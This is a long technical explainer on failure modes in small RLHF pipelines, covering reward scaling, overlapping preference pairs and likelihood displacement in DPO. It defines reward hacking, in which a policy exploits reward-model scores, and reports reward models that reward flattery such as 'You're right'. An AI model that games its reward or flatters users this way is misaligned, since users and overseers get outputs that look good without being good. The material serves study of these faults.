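# Failure modes of reward scaling and preference data in small-scale RLHF pipelines

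## How a small RLHF pipeline works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. It suits tasks where quality is hard to define but fairly easy to recognise, such as writing a poem. People, or another model in their place, compare pairs of answers. A separate model learns from those comparisons to score any answer with a single number, and a training algorithm then shifts the language model towards answers with higher scores. OpenAI brought the method to wide attention with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Human raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

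A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, π, and write π(y | x) for the probability that it gives answer y to query x. The query, which many papers call the prompt, is the text the model has to answer.

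### From a query to a preference pair

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates the stages with one query, a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. A freshly pretrained model has learned only to continue text, so it may well respond with another request or a paragraph about aquariums.

In supervised fine-tuning, the team collects queries with good answers and trains the model to raise the probability of each token in those answers. For InstructGPT, this stage used about 13,000 queries, with answers from hired contractors. One copy of the resulting model becomes the policy that reinforcement learning will change, while another stays frozen as the reference model to preserve the policy's starting point.

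The next step is to collect preference pairs, each consisting of two texts for the same query, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. Lambert obtained two goldfish poems from GPT-4.5 by asking once with the rule about the letter g and once without it. The first poem, which opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow", follows the rule throughout, while the second, which opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides", breaks it immediately. For the query that includes the rule, the first poem is therefore the preferred text and the second the rejected one, and no human had to judge them. More often, a labeller reads two answers and chooses between them.

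The label records only which poem was better, so the pair is valid even if both poems are poor. Labels are also noisy, and InstructGPT's labellers, who had passed a screening test, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Human labels are expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at around $500,000, and notes that many new teams instead use labels from another AI model or a reward model that someone else has already trained. A small team therefore often works with comparisons that it did not produce and may never have checked for flaws.

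### The reward model and its loss

The reward model usually starts as a copy of the supervised model. The engineer replaces the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities, with a layer that has one output. The new model takes a query x and an answer y and returns one number, r(x, y). This is the raw score, before any shifting, scaling or clipping.

Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss, which takes its name from a statistical model of paired comparisons:

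L = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ]

Here y⁺ is the preferred text, y⁻ is the rejected text, and E is the average over all pairs in the data. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Applied to the score of y⁺ minus the score of y⁻, it estimates the probability that a labeller would choose y⁺. A difference of 0 corresponds to 50%, a difference of 1 to about 73%, and a difference of 2 to about 88%. The negative logarithm turns this probability into a loss, which is small when the reward model assigns high probability to the labeller's actual choice.

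Suppose the reward model scores the rule-keeping goldfish poem 2.0 and the other poem 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the rule-keeping poem has a 0.82 probability of being preferred, and the loss is 0.20. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70, and training would push much harder to raise the rule-keeping poem's score relative to the other's. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5, because the loss depends only on the difference. For this reason, OpenAI's team added a constant to InstructGPT's reward scores before reinforcement learning so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

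The number of pairs in a dataset can be a misleading measure of how much a reward model can learn from it. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine answers to each query, which yields 6 to 36 pairs with answers in common. When the team shuffled the pairs from all queries into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, fitting the training pairs at the expense of new ones. Processing all the pairs from each query together fixed the overfitting. A team with only a few thousand pairs is less able to tolerate this mistake, and should probably count queries as well as pairs.

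### Updating the policy

In the last stage, the policy generates answers to a new set of queries (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights. This is a simplified form of reinforcement learning. A program learning to play a game makes many moves in sequence, each of which changes the position. Lambert points out that RLHF normally involves one query, one complete answer and one score, and that the answer does not affect which query comes next.

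The reward model has seen only a limited range of texts, and its scores mean little outside that range. A policy that trains on the score alone can drift into odd texts that happen to score well. This is reward hacking: gaining reward in ways that do not improve the thing the reward stands for. The usual safeguard is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference model. The quantity to maximise is then

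J(π) = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

where E is now the average over queries x from the training set and over answers y that the policy itself writes. The term r(x, y) is the reward model's score, and π_ref is the reference model. The fraction compares how probable the answer is under the policy with how probable it was at the start. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm of that fraction is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another; it is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets the price, and the whole second term is the KL penalty.

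If each token of a hundred-token poem becomes about 10% more probable than it was under the reference model, the whole poem becomes about 22,000 times more probable. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 10, so at β = 0.05 the penalty is half a point of reward, a third of the difference between the two goldfish poems' rewards.

Researchers choose quite different values for the KL coefficient β. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05 for most of its runs and 0.0325 with 70-billion-parameter reward models, on the view that better reward models are harder for a policy to exploit. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) used 0.001. These settings are not directly comparable, because β converts log-probabilities into points of reward, and reward models can differ in scale.

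Ordinary differentiation is not enough to maximise J, because the score arrives only after the policy has sampled a finished text, and gradients cannot pass back through the sampling. Policy gradient algorithms avoid this problem by working from the sampled answers. For each answer, the algorithm computes the direction in which to change the weights to make that answer more probable, then takes a step in that direction multiplied by a measure of how good the answer was. The answer becomes more probable if this number is positive and less probable if it is negative. REINFORCE, the simplest of these algorithms, does little more than this.

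The multiplying number is best taken as an advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline, ideally the expected reward for that query. If goldfish poems from the current policy average 1.25, the poem that scored 2.0 has an advantage of 0.75 and the poem that scored 0.5 has an advantage of −0.75, so training encourages the first and discourages the second. Lambert describes the baseline as a way to reduce noise without changing the average direction of the update, provided the baseline does not depend on the particular answer.

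Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, adds a clipped probability ratio and a value model. PPO takes several steps on each batch of answers so it needs to generate fewer of them, but after the first step those answers come from a slightly outdated policy. To correct for this, PPO weights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and it clips the ratio to limit how far a single batch can move the policy. For example, suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the policy generated it and has a positive advantage. With the common clipping range of 0.2, raising its probability above 0.12 doesn't improve the training objective any further. The value model is another network that predicts the remaining reward at each token, which PPO uses as a learned baseline. Teams often initialize it from a copy of the reward model.

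Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipping but drops its value model. The policy writes several answers to the same query, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. If four poems about goldfish score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, the average is 1.0, so the update makes the first poem more likely and the last two less likely, while the second contributes nothing. The standard version also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

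Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the same preference pairs, without a separate reward model and without generating new answers during training. It raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one, with each measured against its probability under the reference model. A parameter β again controls how closely the policy stays to its starting point. Only two models have to fit in memory, which partly explains DPO's appeal to teams with little hardware.

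### What counts as small-scale

"Small-scale" here means models of about 70 million to 8 billion parameters, trained on a few thousand to about a hundred thousand preference pairs with one to eight GPUs. InstructGPT, whose largest policy had 175 billion parameters, was well outside that range, as are current industrial recipes. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe that Lambert describes, uses about a million supervised examples and about a million preference pairs. As of 2026, the leading commercial models go through many rounds of training, in which RLHF is one of several methods.

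Memory is a major limit on the size of the models a small pipeline can train. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes. PPO keeps four models in memory (policy, reference, reward and value), so at that size the weights alone take up 64 gigabytes. The policy and value models need additional memory because they are being trained, which requires storing data such as gradients and optimizer states. Teams reduce memory use with smaller models, with GRPO or DPO, or with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

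Compute use varies widely among small pipelines. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (Haque, Islam and Karray, 2026) ran all its experiments on models of 70 to 410 million parameters, using two RTX A6000 cards for a total of about 16 GPU-hours. A replication by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, published in ICLR Blogposts as *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, needed roughly eight A100 cards for three days per run. That is about 576 GPU-hours per run, 36 times the first paper's total. Datasets can also be small. *SHARD* (2026) trained with DPO and LoRA for one pass over 6,000 pairs from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness.

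Much academic research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, depends on runs like these. Often the research uses RLHF to study something else. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* tests whether further training removes an edit made to steer a model's behaviour. One kind of further training it uses is PPO, with about 420 updates on batches of 256 and an off-the-shelf 8-billion-parameter reward model. A fault in such a pipeline can affect a study's findings even when the study isn't about reward models.

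Replication also depends on small runs, because outside groups can rarely pay for larger ones. Small models make it affordable to repeat a run and see how much of a result is due to chance. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) trained every stage at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with four random seeds, which few groups could do at 175 billion. Some small models are the intended product, because a model has to be small to run on a user's own device, where it can work without sending private text to a server.

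Three faults can occur in a small RLHF pipeline without producing an error message. The update may use raw scores without subtracting a baseline, so the arbitrary level of the scores becomes part of the training signal. The preferred and rejected texts in a pair may share most of their wording or internal representation. The queries may also contain format cues, which are features of layout or template that predict the reward regardless of the answer's content.

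## What a reward model learns when the two texts of a pair are nearly the same

Because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, whatever the preferred and rejected texts have in common cancels out. When they share nearly all their wording, the reward model learns from the few differences between them. These may reflect the quality the labeller had in mind or something incidental, such as a missing full stop.

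### Where the overlap comes from

Some overlap is shared conversation history. Each text in Anthropic's hh-rlhf collection is a whole dialogue, and the two dialogues in a pair usually differ only in the final reply. The shared history is part of the query and is harmless unless the pipeline shortens long inputs to save memory. Cutting from the end removes the only part that differs, so the reward model receives two identical texts with opposite labels. Labellers may also choose between replies at every turn, and the conversation then continues from the preferred one. Lambert notes that one long conversation then yields many training queries, which can bias the data if done carelessly.

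A team without labellers can make a rejected text by damaging the preferred one. One study of very small models does this by cutting the text short or shuffling its words. Everything in a truncated text is also in the preferred text, and a shuffled text differs from the original only in word order.

Making one text by editing the other also produces overlap. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) used answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the rejected texts and had GPT-4 Turbo improve each one while changing as little as possible. On average, 43% of the distinct tokens in a pair appeared in both texts. *VaPR* (2025), which covers models that read images as well as text, instead makes a targeted edit to the chosen text to produce the rejected one. This keeps their length and style close even in answers of more than 100 tokens.

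Overlap can also arise without editing, because a policy with a narrow style gives similar answers to the same query. Two samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct shared 39% of their distinct tokens, almost as many as the edited pairs, while answers from different models shared 18%. Lambert advises collecting pairs from the policy's own family of models, which is good for RLHF but makes such overlap more likely. hh-rlhf follows that pattern, and *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reports many more similar pairs in it than in UltraFeedback, which draws its answers from 17 models.

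Overlap in wording is only a rough guide to how similarly the reward model represents two texts. The model computes its score from a single vector, its final-layer representation of the text, and changing one digit in the text may change that vector a lot or hardly at all.

### What is left for the head to learn

In a standard reward model, the last layer (the head) is linear. It multiplies each number in the representation h by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

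r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Write h⁺ and h⁻ for the representations of the preferred and rejected texts. The difference between their scores is

Δr = w · (h⁺ − h⁻)

and the constant b has already cancelled. The loss for the pair is −log σ(Δr). Its derivative with respect to Δr is −(1 − σ(Δr)), and the derivative of Δr with respect to w is h⁺ − h⁻. Gradient descent moves against the product of the two, so each step adds to w a small multiple of

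(1 − σ(Δr)) (h⁺ − h⁻)

The first factor is the reward model's error, which is close to 1 if the model confidently ranks the pair wrong and close to 0 if it confidently ranks the pair right. The second factor sets the direction of the step. A feature with the same value in both texts contributes nothing to that direction, however important the feature is.

If the preferred text is the eight-line goldfish poem and the rejected text is its first three lines, which stop at a comma, both texts are about a goldfish and both obey the rule about the letter g. Subtracting one text's representation from the other's removes most of the information about the topic and the rule, and leaves the difference in length and the abrupt ending. A reward model could rank thousands of such pairs almost perfectly, including new ones made the same way, and still be unable to detect whether a poem follows the rule.

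Training also updates the rest of the network, called the backbone. By the same calculation, each step moves h⁺ along w and h⁻ in the opposite direction, which pushes the two representations apart.

### How close pairs can inflate the reward scale

Suppose, for illustration, that the representations in a typical pair are 0.1 apart. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so a score gap of 1 needs a head weight vector w with a length of at least 10, and exactly 10 if w points along the difference. If the policy later writes two answers during reinforcement learning whose representations differ by 2 in that same direction, their scores will be 20 apart.

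A reward gap of 20 implies that a labeller would pick the lower-scoring text about once in 500 million comparisons. A gap that size also far outweighs the usual KL penalty. At β = 0.05, a gain of 20 points offsets the KL penalty on a log-probability ratio of 400, compared with a ratio of 10 for the hundred-token poem in the earlier example.

How far the gap grows depends on the labels. Suppose a certain cue marks the preferred text in a fraction p of pairs and the reward model has nothing else to go on. The average loss is then lowest where σ(Δr) = p, which means

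Δr = log( p / (1 − p) )

The gap that minimises the loss is 0.41 for p = 0.6 and 2.2 for p = 0.9. For p = 1 no gap minimises it, because a larger gap always lowers the loss further. Noisy human labels therefore limit the inflation, as long as the model does not memorise individual pairs. Manufactured pairs in which the rejected text always lacks its ending do not limit it, because their p is 1.

In practice, the head may hardly grow. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trained reward models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and found that the norm of the head's weights stayed near 1, its value at random initialization. They attribute this to the gradient derived above, which starts small because the representations start close together and shrinks further as the ranking improves. The backbone, however, steadily moved the preferred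 and rejected representations further apart over a single pass through the data.

This changes where the inflation happens more than whether it happens. With a head of norm 1, the backbone has to stretch 0.1 into 1. If it stretches all texts by the same factor in that direction, a difference of 2 still becomes 20. A deep network can stretch some texts more than others, so 20 is possible but not certain. Hong and colleagues used UltraFeedback, whose pairs are fairly dissimilar, and did not vary the overlap. Their result establishes that the loss tends to stretch representations, but the extra effect of close pairs remains an inference from the algebra. If a team freezes the backbone to save memory and trains only the head, the example applies as stated.

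### Close pairs in mixed data

In a dataset that mixes close and distant pairs, the more likely problem is that the reward model learns too little from the close ones. When the reward head is updated on a pair, the pair's score gap changes in proportion to the square of the distance between its two representations. If the model is equally wrong about two pairs, one 0.1 apart and the other 2 apart, an update on the distant pair corrects its gap 400 times as much as an update on the close pair does.

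Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, confirmed the pattern in real reward models. When they grouped pairs by how wrong the model was on them, larger distances came with larger updates within each group. In RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest updates. The model represents a correct program and a copy with one logical error similarly, and plain training does little to separate them.

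Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the recent average distance divided by the pair's own distance. They tested it with 80,000 pairs on backbones of 2 and 3 billion parameters. Across four combinations of model and dataset, accuracy rose by 3 to 8 points on reasoning pairs and by 1 to 2 points overall. Accuracy fell slightly elsewhere. For example, with Llama-3.2-3B and the Skywork dataset, accuracy on chat fell from 86.0% to 83.8%.

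These results suggest that the risks for a small pipeline depend on its data. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so a dataset made entirely of close pairs still trains at normal speed and can inflate the reward scale. In mixed data, distant pairs dominate training, and Adam does not correct this. NormBT does, but it would also amplify any labeling mistakes in close pairs. Xie and colleagues argue for NormBT on well-curated data, where a small distance usually means a hard but valid comparison.

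### Labels on near-ties

Label noise depends mainly on how much two texts differ in quality rather than in wording. Two proofs may differ by one sign, with one right and the other wrong, while two unrelated poems may be equally good.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that annotators make more errors on slight preferences than on strong ones, since it is fairly clear when one answer is much better. One of its loss functions therefore counts the strongest preferences three times as heavily as the slightest. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested the idea on HelpSteer3, a later dataset in the same series, by hiding one annotator's judgement and checking whether stronger judgements from the others predicted its direction. The test supports the view that strength labels carry information, but it can't distinguish a large difference in quality from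 a moderate one that is easy to judge.

Simulations often include this noise. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives each simulated label a probability σ(βΔr) of being correct. Here Δr is the true difference in quality, and β, normally 1, measures the annotator's care. With β = 1, a difference of 0.1 yields a correct label only 52% of the time. The formula is an assumption borrowed from psychology, though it agrees with what HelpSteer2-Preference reports.

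A reward model that can recognise a near-tie should give the two texts similar rewards. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models predicted similar reward gaps for pairs on which annotators disagreed and pairs on which they agreed, even after training on every annotator's label separately. The policy then gets about as much reward for taking one side of a dispute as for avoiding a clear mistake.

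Reward models can nevertheless tolerate a lot of random error. Shen and colleagues swapped the labels on 30% of training pairs, and most of their reward models kept 90% or more of their best accuracy, though a 7-billion-parameter model trained on hh-rlhf kept only 79%. As the noise increased, the models' predicted probabilities drifted towards 50%, faster with hh-rlhf than with UltraFeedback. The researchers take this as a sign that hh-rlhf was noisier to begin with. Random swaps are a mild test, however, because they affect easy and hard pairs equally, and most easy pairs keep their correct labels. Errors that cluster in near-ties affect distinctions that a model can't learn from easy pairs.

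### What reward models picked up from hh-rlhf

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two 435-million-parameter reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. Only one had been trained on hh-rlhf's 160,800 pairs, along with other data. GPT-4 Turbo marked every text for 19 features. Two were targets, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 were "spoiler features" such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which a reward model may learn by accident. A regression estimated how many reward points each feature was worth, with a separate term for each pair to account for the text its two entries shared.

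The training largely worked. Harmlessness went from lowering the score by 0.85 points to raising it by 2.09, and the points added for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. But the trained model still ranked the rejected text first in 26% of the training pairs. In 8% of pairs, it was wrong and the other model was right.

Similarity between the texts is part of the explanation. GPT-4 Turbo gave each text yes-or-no ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, and in 73% of pairs the ratings favoured neither text. Such coarse ratings probably exaggerate the similarity, but the researchers also read pairs themselves and often could not tell the texts apart. Bad human labels also contributed. When GPT-4 Turbo did prefer one text, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that both reward models had ranked correctly and 34% of the pairs that both had ranked incorrectly.

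When two scores are nearly equal, a small change in tone can reverse their order. The researchers had another model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different style without changing the meaning, and the share ranked correctly fell from 74% to 71%. Sentiment was the only feature they tested that had a statistically significant effect. Making the preferred text less positive raised the odds of a misranking by 13%.

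*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* examined a reward model of about 7 billion parameters, built on GPT-J and also trained on hh-rlhf. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits a model's internal state into thousands of features, many of which a person can interpret. Removing a feature shows how much it contributes to the score. Removing the feature for "I don't know" raised the score of one preferred answer from 4.79 to 6.02. Web addresses lowered the score so much that a fake address scored lower than an unrelated fact about Paris. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score. Telling the user "You're right" and using ordinary punctuation also raised the score.

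The reward model's odd scores reasonably reflect its training data. A reader of the study counted 940 pairs in which "https://" appeared only in the rejected text and 199 in which it appeared only in the preferred text. Penalizing web addresses therefore favors the preferred text in 83% of these pairs, and by the formula for the best gap, a reward model with no other information would subtract 1.55 points for one. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165, which gives a penalty of 0.33 points.

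This study is better evidence for shortcuts in general than for the effect of overlap, because it examined the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps and not the close ones. GPT-J is also an old, weak model. One commenter doubted that ChatGPT's reward model would have the same faults, but a small pipeline is likely to use something closer to GPT-J. *reWordBench* (2025) found that even state-of-the-art reward models did substantially worse after rewordings that should not have changed the ranking.

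### The case for making pairs similar on purpose

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same algebra. Two unrelated answers differ in dozens of ways, most of them irrelevant, and the label doesn't identify which difference determined the preference. A minimal edit removes the irrelevant differences, so the vector h⁺ − h⁻ becomes shorter, but a larger share of it lies in the right direction.

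Their most informative comparison uses two datasets in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote all the preferred texts and Llama-3-8B-Instruct all the rejected ones. In one, GPT-4 Turbo revised Llama's answer, and in the other it wrote its own from scratch. The team trained Llama on each dataset with several objectives, including DPO and their own APO-zero, which explicitly raises the probability of preferred texts and lowers that of rejected ones. They then tested it on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The table gives the average change in score, in percentage points, over 18 checkpoints on the June 2024 questions. It also includes results for ordinary pairs, in which GPT-4 Turbo chose between two of Llama's answers.

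| How the pairs were made | APO-zero | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo revises Llama's answer | +2.93 | −1.68 |
| GPT-4 Turbo writes its own answer | −2.72 | −6.94 |
| GPT-4 Turbo picks between two Llama answers | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Revisions beat fresh answers by more than 5 points under both objectives. The same model wrote both sets of preferred texts, so its greater ability can't explain the gap, which is strong evidence that controlling the differences within a pair helps. But revisions beat the ordinary pairs only with APO-zero. With DPO, they did worse than the ordinary pairs on these questions and about as well on a second set from August. DPO is particularly prone to likelihood displacement when the two texts are similar, meaning that the probability of the preferred text falls during training.

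The experiment trained policies directly, so it does not show how a reward model would respond to revised pairs. The revisions were also less minimal than the name suggests, with an average of 1,108 single-character edits between the two texts. They did not completely isolate quality, either. After DPO, answers from the model trained on revisions had grown by 966 characters, compared with 341 for the ordinary pairs, so GPT-4 Turbo had probably added length as well as quality. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest telling the reviser not to add length.

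Later work on DPO favours pairs with a moderate gap in quality. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model score answers from 0 to 9 and trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on 30,000 pairs at a time. Averaged across benchmarks, pairs 2 or 3 points apart gave results 1.3 points better than pairs 1 point apart and 5.4 points better than pairs at least 4 points apart. The scores measure quality, not similarity of wording, but the results suggest that near-ties and obvious contrasts are both less useful for training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) adds that a larger contrast helps mostly because the preferred text tends to be better.

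He and colleagues also found a shortcut unrelated to overlap. The average score was 23.4 when the policy's own model had written every preferred text and other models every rejected one, 15.9 when the roles were reversed, and 29.4 when the two sources were mixed. The researchers suspect that training relied on the style of one model, so dissimilar pairs need checking for such cues too.

Close pairs are worth making when the texts differ only in the quality to be rewarded and someone can verify the difference. A program with a single bug, paired with a version that passes its tests, meets both conditions. A poem paired with a truncated copy does not, because the label is reliable but only marks which text is complete. Two samples from a narrow policy may also fail, because the difference between them is real but too slight for anyone to label consistently.

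Even a well-made pair of similar texts is of little use if the reward model can't represent the difference between them. The most direct evidence on model size comes from Shen and colleagues, who trained reward models on pairs whose texts had a cosine similarity below 0.8 (1 means identical in direction) and compared them with models trained on random samples of the same size. Training on the dissimilar pairs often made a 350-million-parameter model more accurate, but made little difference at 1 billion parameters and above. Dropping the most similar pairs is therefore a sensible default when the reward model is very small and the origin of the pairs is unknown.

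## What overlapping pairs do in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model that could learn shortcuts or inflate the reward scale. But when the two texts in a pair are similar, training can make the preferred text less likely, along with the rejected one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred texts even though training has reduced the loss.

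### The loss and what cancels out of it

DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces the reward model's score with β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), which reflects how much more probable an answer has become since training began. The loss is

L = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) ) ]

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both inner logarithms are 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69.

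The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the query and the tokens before it. Suppose both texts open with the same passage p, after which the preferred text continues with a and the rejected text with b. Then log π(p | x) appears in both sums and subtraction removes it, and the same happens for the reference model. The policy enters the loss only through

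log π(a | x, p) − log π(b | x, p)

The opening shared by the chosen and rejected responses contributes exactly zero to the gradient. Its probability can still change, because training on the later tokens updates the same weights. Words that appear in both responses after they diverge don't cancel exactly, because the policy predicts them from different preceding text.

When DPO compares the goldfish poem with a copy cut off after three lines, the three shared lines cancel. This leaves the last five lines of the preferred text and the end marker of the rejected text, so DPO raises the probability of those five lines and lowers the probability of stopping at the comma where the copy ends. If the pipeline omits the end marker, nothing remains on the rejected side, and the loss only raises the probability of the ending. Some real pairs cancel completely. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues,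 2025) gives an example from UltraFeedback in which the preferred and rejected texts are both the single word "Female."

### How the loss can improve while the preferred text becomes less likely

In the table below, the middle column shows displacement and the last column shows a better outcome. The loss assumes β = 0.1.

| | Before training | After, with displacement | After, without displacement |
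|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of preferred text | −2 | −3 | −2 |
| Log-probability of rejected text | −2.1 | −6 | −5 |
| Lead of preferred text | 0.1 | 3 | 3 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.559 | 0.559 |
| Probability of preferred text | 0.135 | 0.050 | 0.135 |
| Probability of all other answers | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Both outcomes have the same loss because the lead is the same. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If a policy minimises the DPO loss, multiplying its probabilities for all the dataset's answers to a query by a common factor keeps the loss at its minimum. The remaining probability can be spread over other answers in any way, because the loss does not measure what the policy would write instead of the preferred text.

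Training can also widen the lead more by lowering the rejected text's log-probability than by raising the preferred text's. A log-probability can't rise above 0, so the preferred text's can rise by at most 2 in the example, while the rejected text's can fall without limit. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) cites an earlier analysis which found that DPO tends to prioritise making rejected texts less likely, and that its behaviour depends strongly on the fine-tuned model it starts from.

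The gradient shows when the preferred text falls too. Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the two texts' log-probabilities, and m for the amount by which the lead has grown since the start. Each step of gradient descent adds to the weights a small multiple of

β σ(−βm) (g⁺ − g⁻)

To a first approximation, this changes the log-probability of the preferred text in proportion to

g⁺ · g⁺ − g⁺ · g⁻

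The preferred text becomes less likely if g⁺ · g⁻ exceeds g⁺ · g⁺. This requires the two gradients to point in broadly similar directions and the rejected text's gradient to be larger. For example, if g⁺ = (1, 0) and g⁻ = (1.5, 0.5), the preferred text changes by −0.5 units and the rejected text by −1, so the preferred text's lead grows by 0.5. Similarity is necessary but not sufficient for displacement in a single pair, since two identical gradients would produce no update.

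### Where the lost probability goes

Razin and colleagues studied displacement in the simplest case, one query with two single-token answers. The queries came from Persona, a dataset of questions about whether a model would make a given statement. After one pass of supervised fine-tuning, the team trained each model on a single query for 100 DPO steps. They repeated this with ten different queries and discarded any run in which the loss rose.

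Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at one stage, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained probability in some runs. Training the same model to prefer "Yes" over "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

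These figures are the largest falls between any two training steps, and the reversals of meaning were mostly short-lived. In the OLMo-1B runs where "No" was the preferred response, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after 5 steps, but by step 25 nearly all the probability had moved to other spellings of "no". In Gemma-2B, the probability of "No" ended far above where it started. The experiment is good evidence that displacement doesn't require long texts, many pairs or a small model, but weaker evidence that a policy will end up giving the opposite answer.

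The reversals follow from how a model scores tokens. Each token has a vector W, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the model's hidden state. A DPO step moves the hidden state along W⁺ − W⁻, the difference between the vectors for the preferred and rejected tokens. The score of any other token z then changes in proportion to W_z · (W⁺ − W⁻).

Suppose each word has a vector whose first number stands for agreement and whose second stands for emphasis. Let "No" be (−1, 0), "Never" (−2, 1) and "Yes" (1, 0). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, −1), and a step of that size lowers the score of "Never" by 3, lowers that of "No" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 1. The lead of "No" over "Never" grows by 2, as intended, but only the score of "Yes" rises. Real vectors can behave similarly. In Gemma-2B, the difference between "No" and "Never" had a length of 0.16 along the vector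 for "No" and 3.14 at right angles to it, so very little of the update was in the direction of "No".

### The CHES score

For longer texts, Razin and colleagues derived a measure that is cheaper than comparing gradients. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred text, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected text. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

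CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

The score is the expression for the change in the preferred text's likelihood, with the sign reversed and hidden states in place of gradients, so a high score predicts a fall in that likelihood. The derivation assumes that training can adjust each hidden state freely. It also replaces many coefficients with 1, although only about 69% of them were positive when the team measured them.

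The score nevertheless predicted displacement well. The team ranked pairs by score from UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, another public preference dataset, and took groups of 512 pairs at five points in each ranking. They trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, the order of the scores matched the severity of displacement perfectly. Preferred texts lost the most probability in the highest-scoring group and gained probability in the low-scoring ones. Results on AlpacaFarm were similar.

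The CHES score partly measures length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the dot products between hidden states from different answers were positive, so a longer rejected text adds more positive terms to the score. If every hidden state were the same, the score would be positive exactly when the rejected text was longer. One of Gemma-2B's highest-scoring pairs has a 268-token preferred tutorial on braiding hair and a 564-token rejected one. One of Llama's lowest-scoring pairs has a 508-token preferred recipe for crab bisque and a 16-token rejected text. Razin and colleagues compared CHES with two other measures of similarity but not with the plain difference in length, so it is unclear how much of its success comes from length alone.

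A rejected text made by truncating the preferred one will usually have a low score, so such pairs should carry little risk of displacement, whatever their other faults. A shuffled copy is as long as the original, so it does not have this advantage.

### Safety training that made refusals rarer

Razin and colleagues found the most harmful case when they trained models solely to refuse unsafe requests. They took about 370 training queries from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two answers to every query. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to other answers and used a small reward model to break ties.

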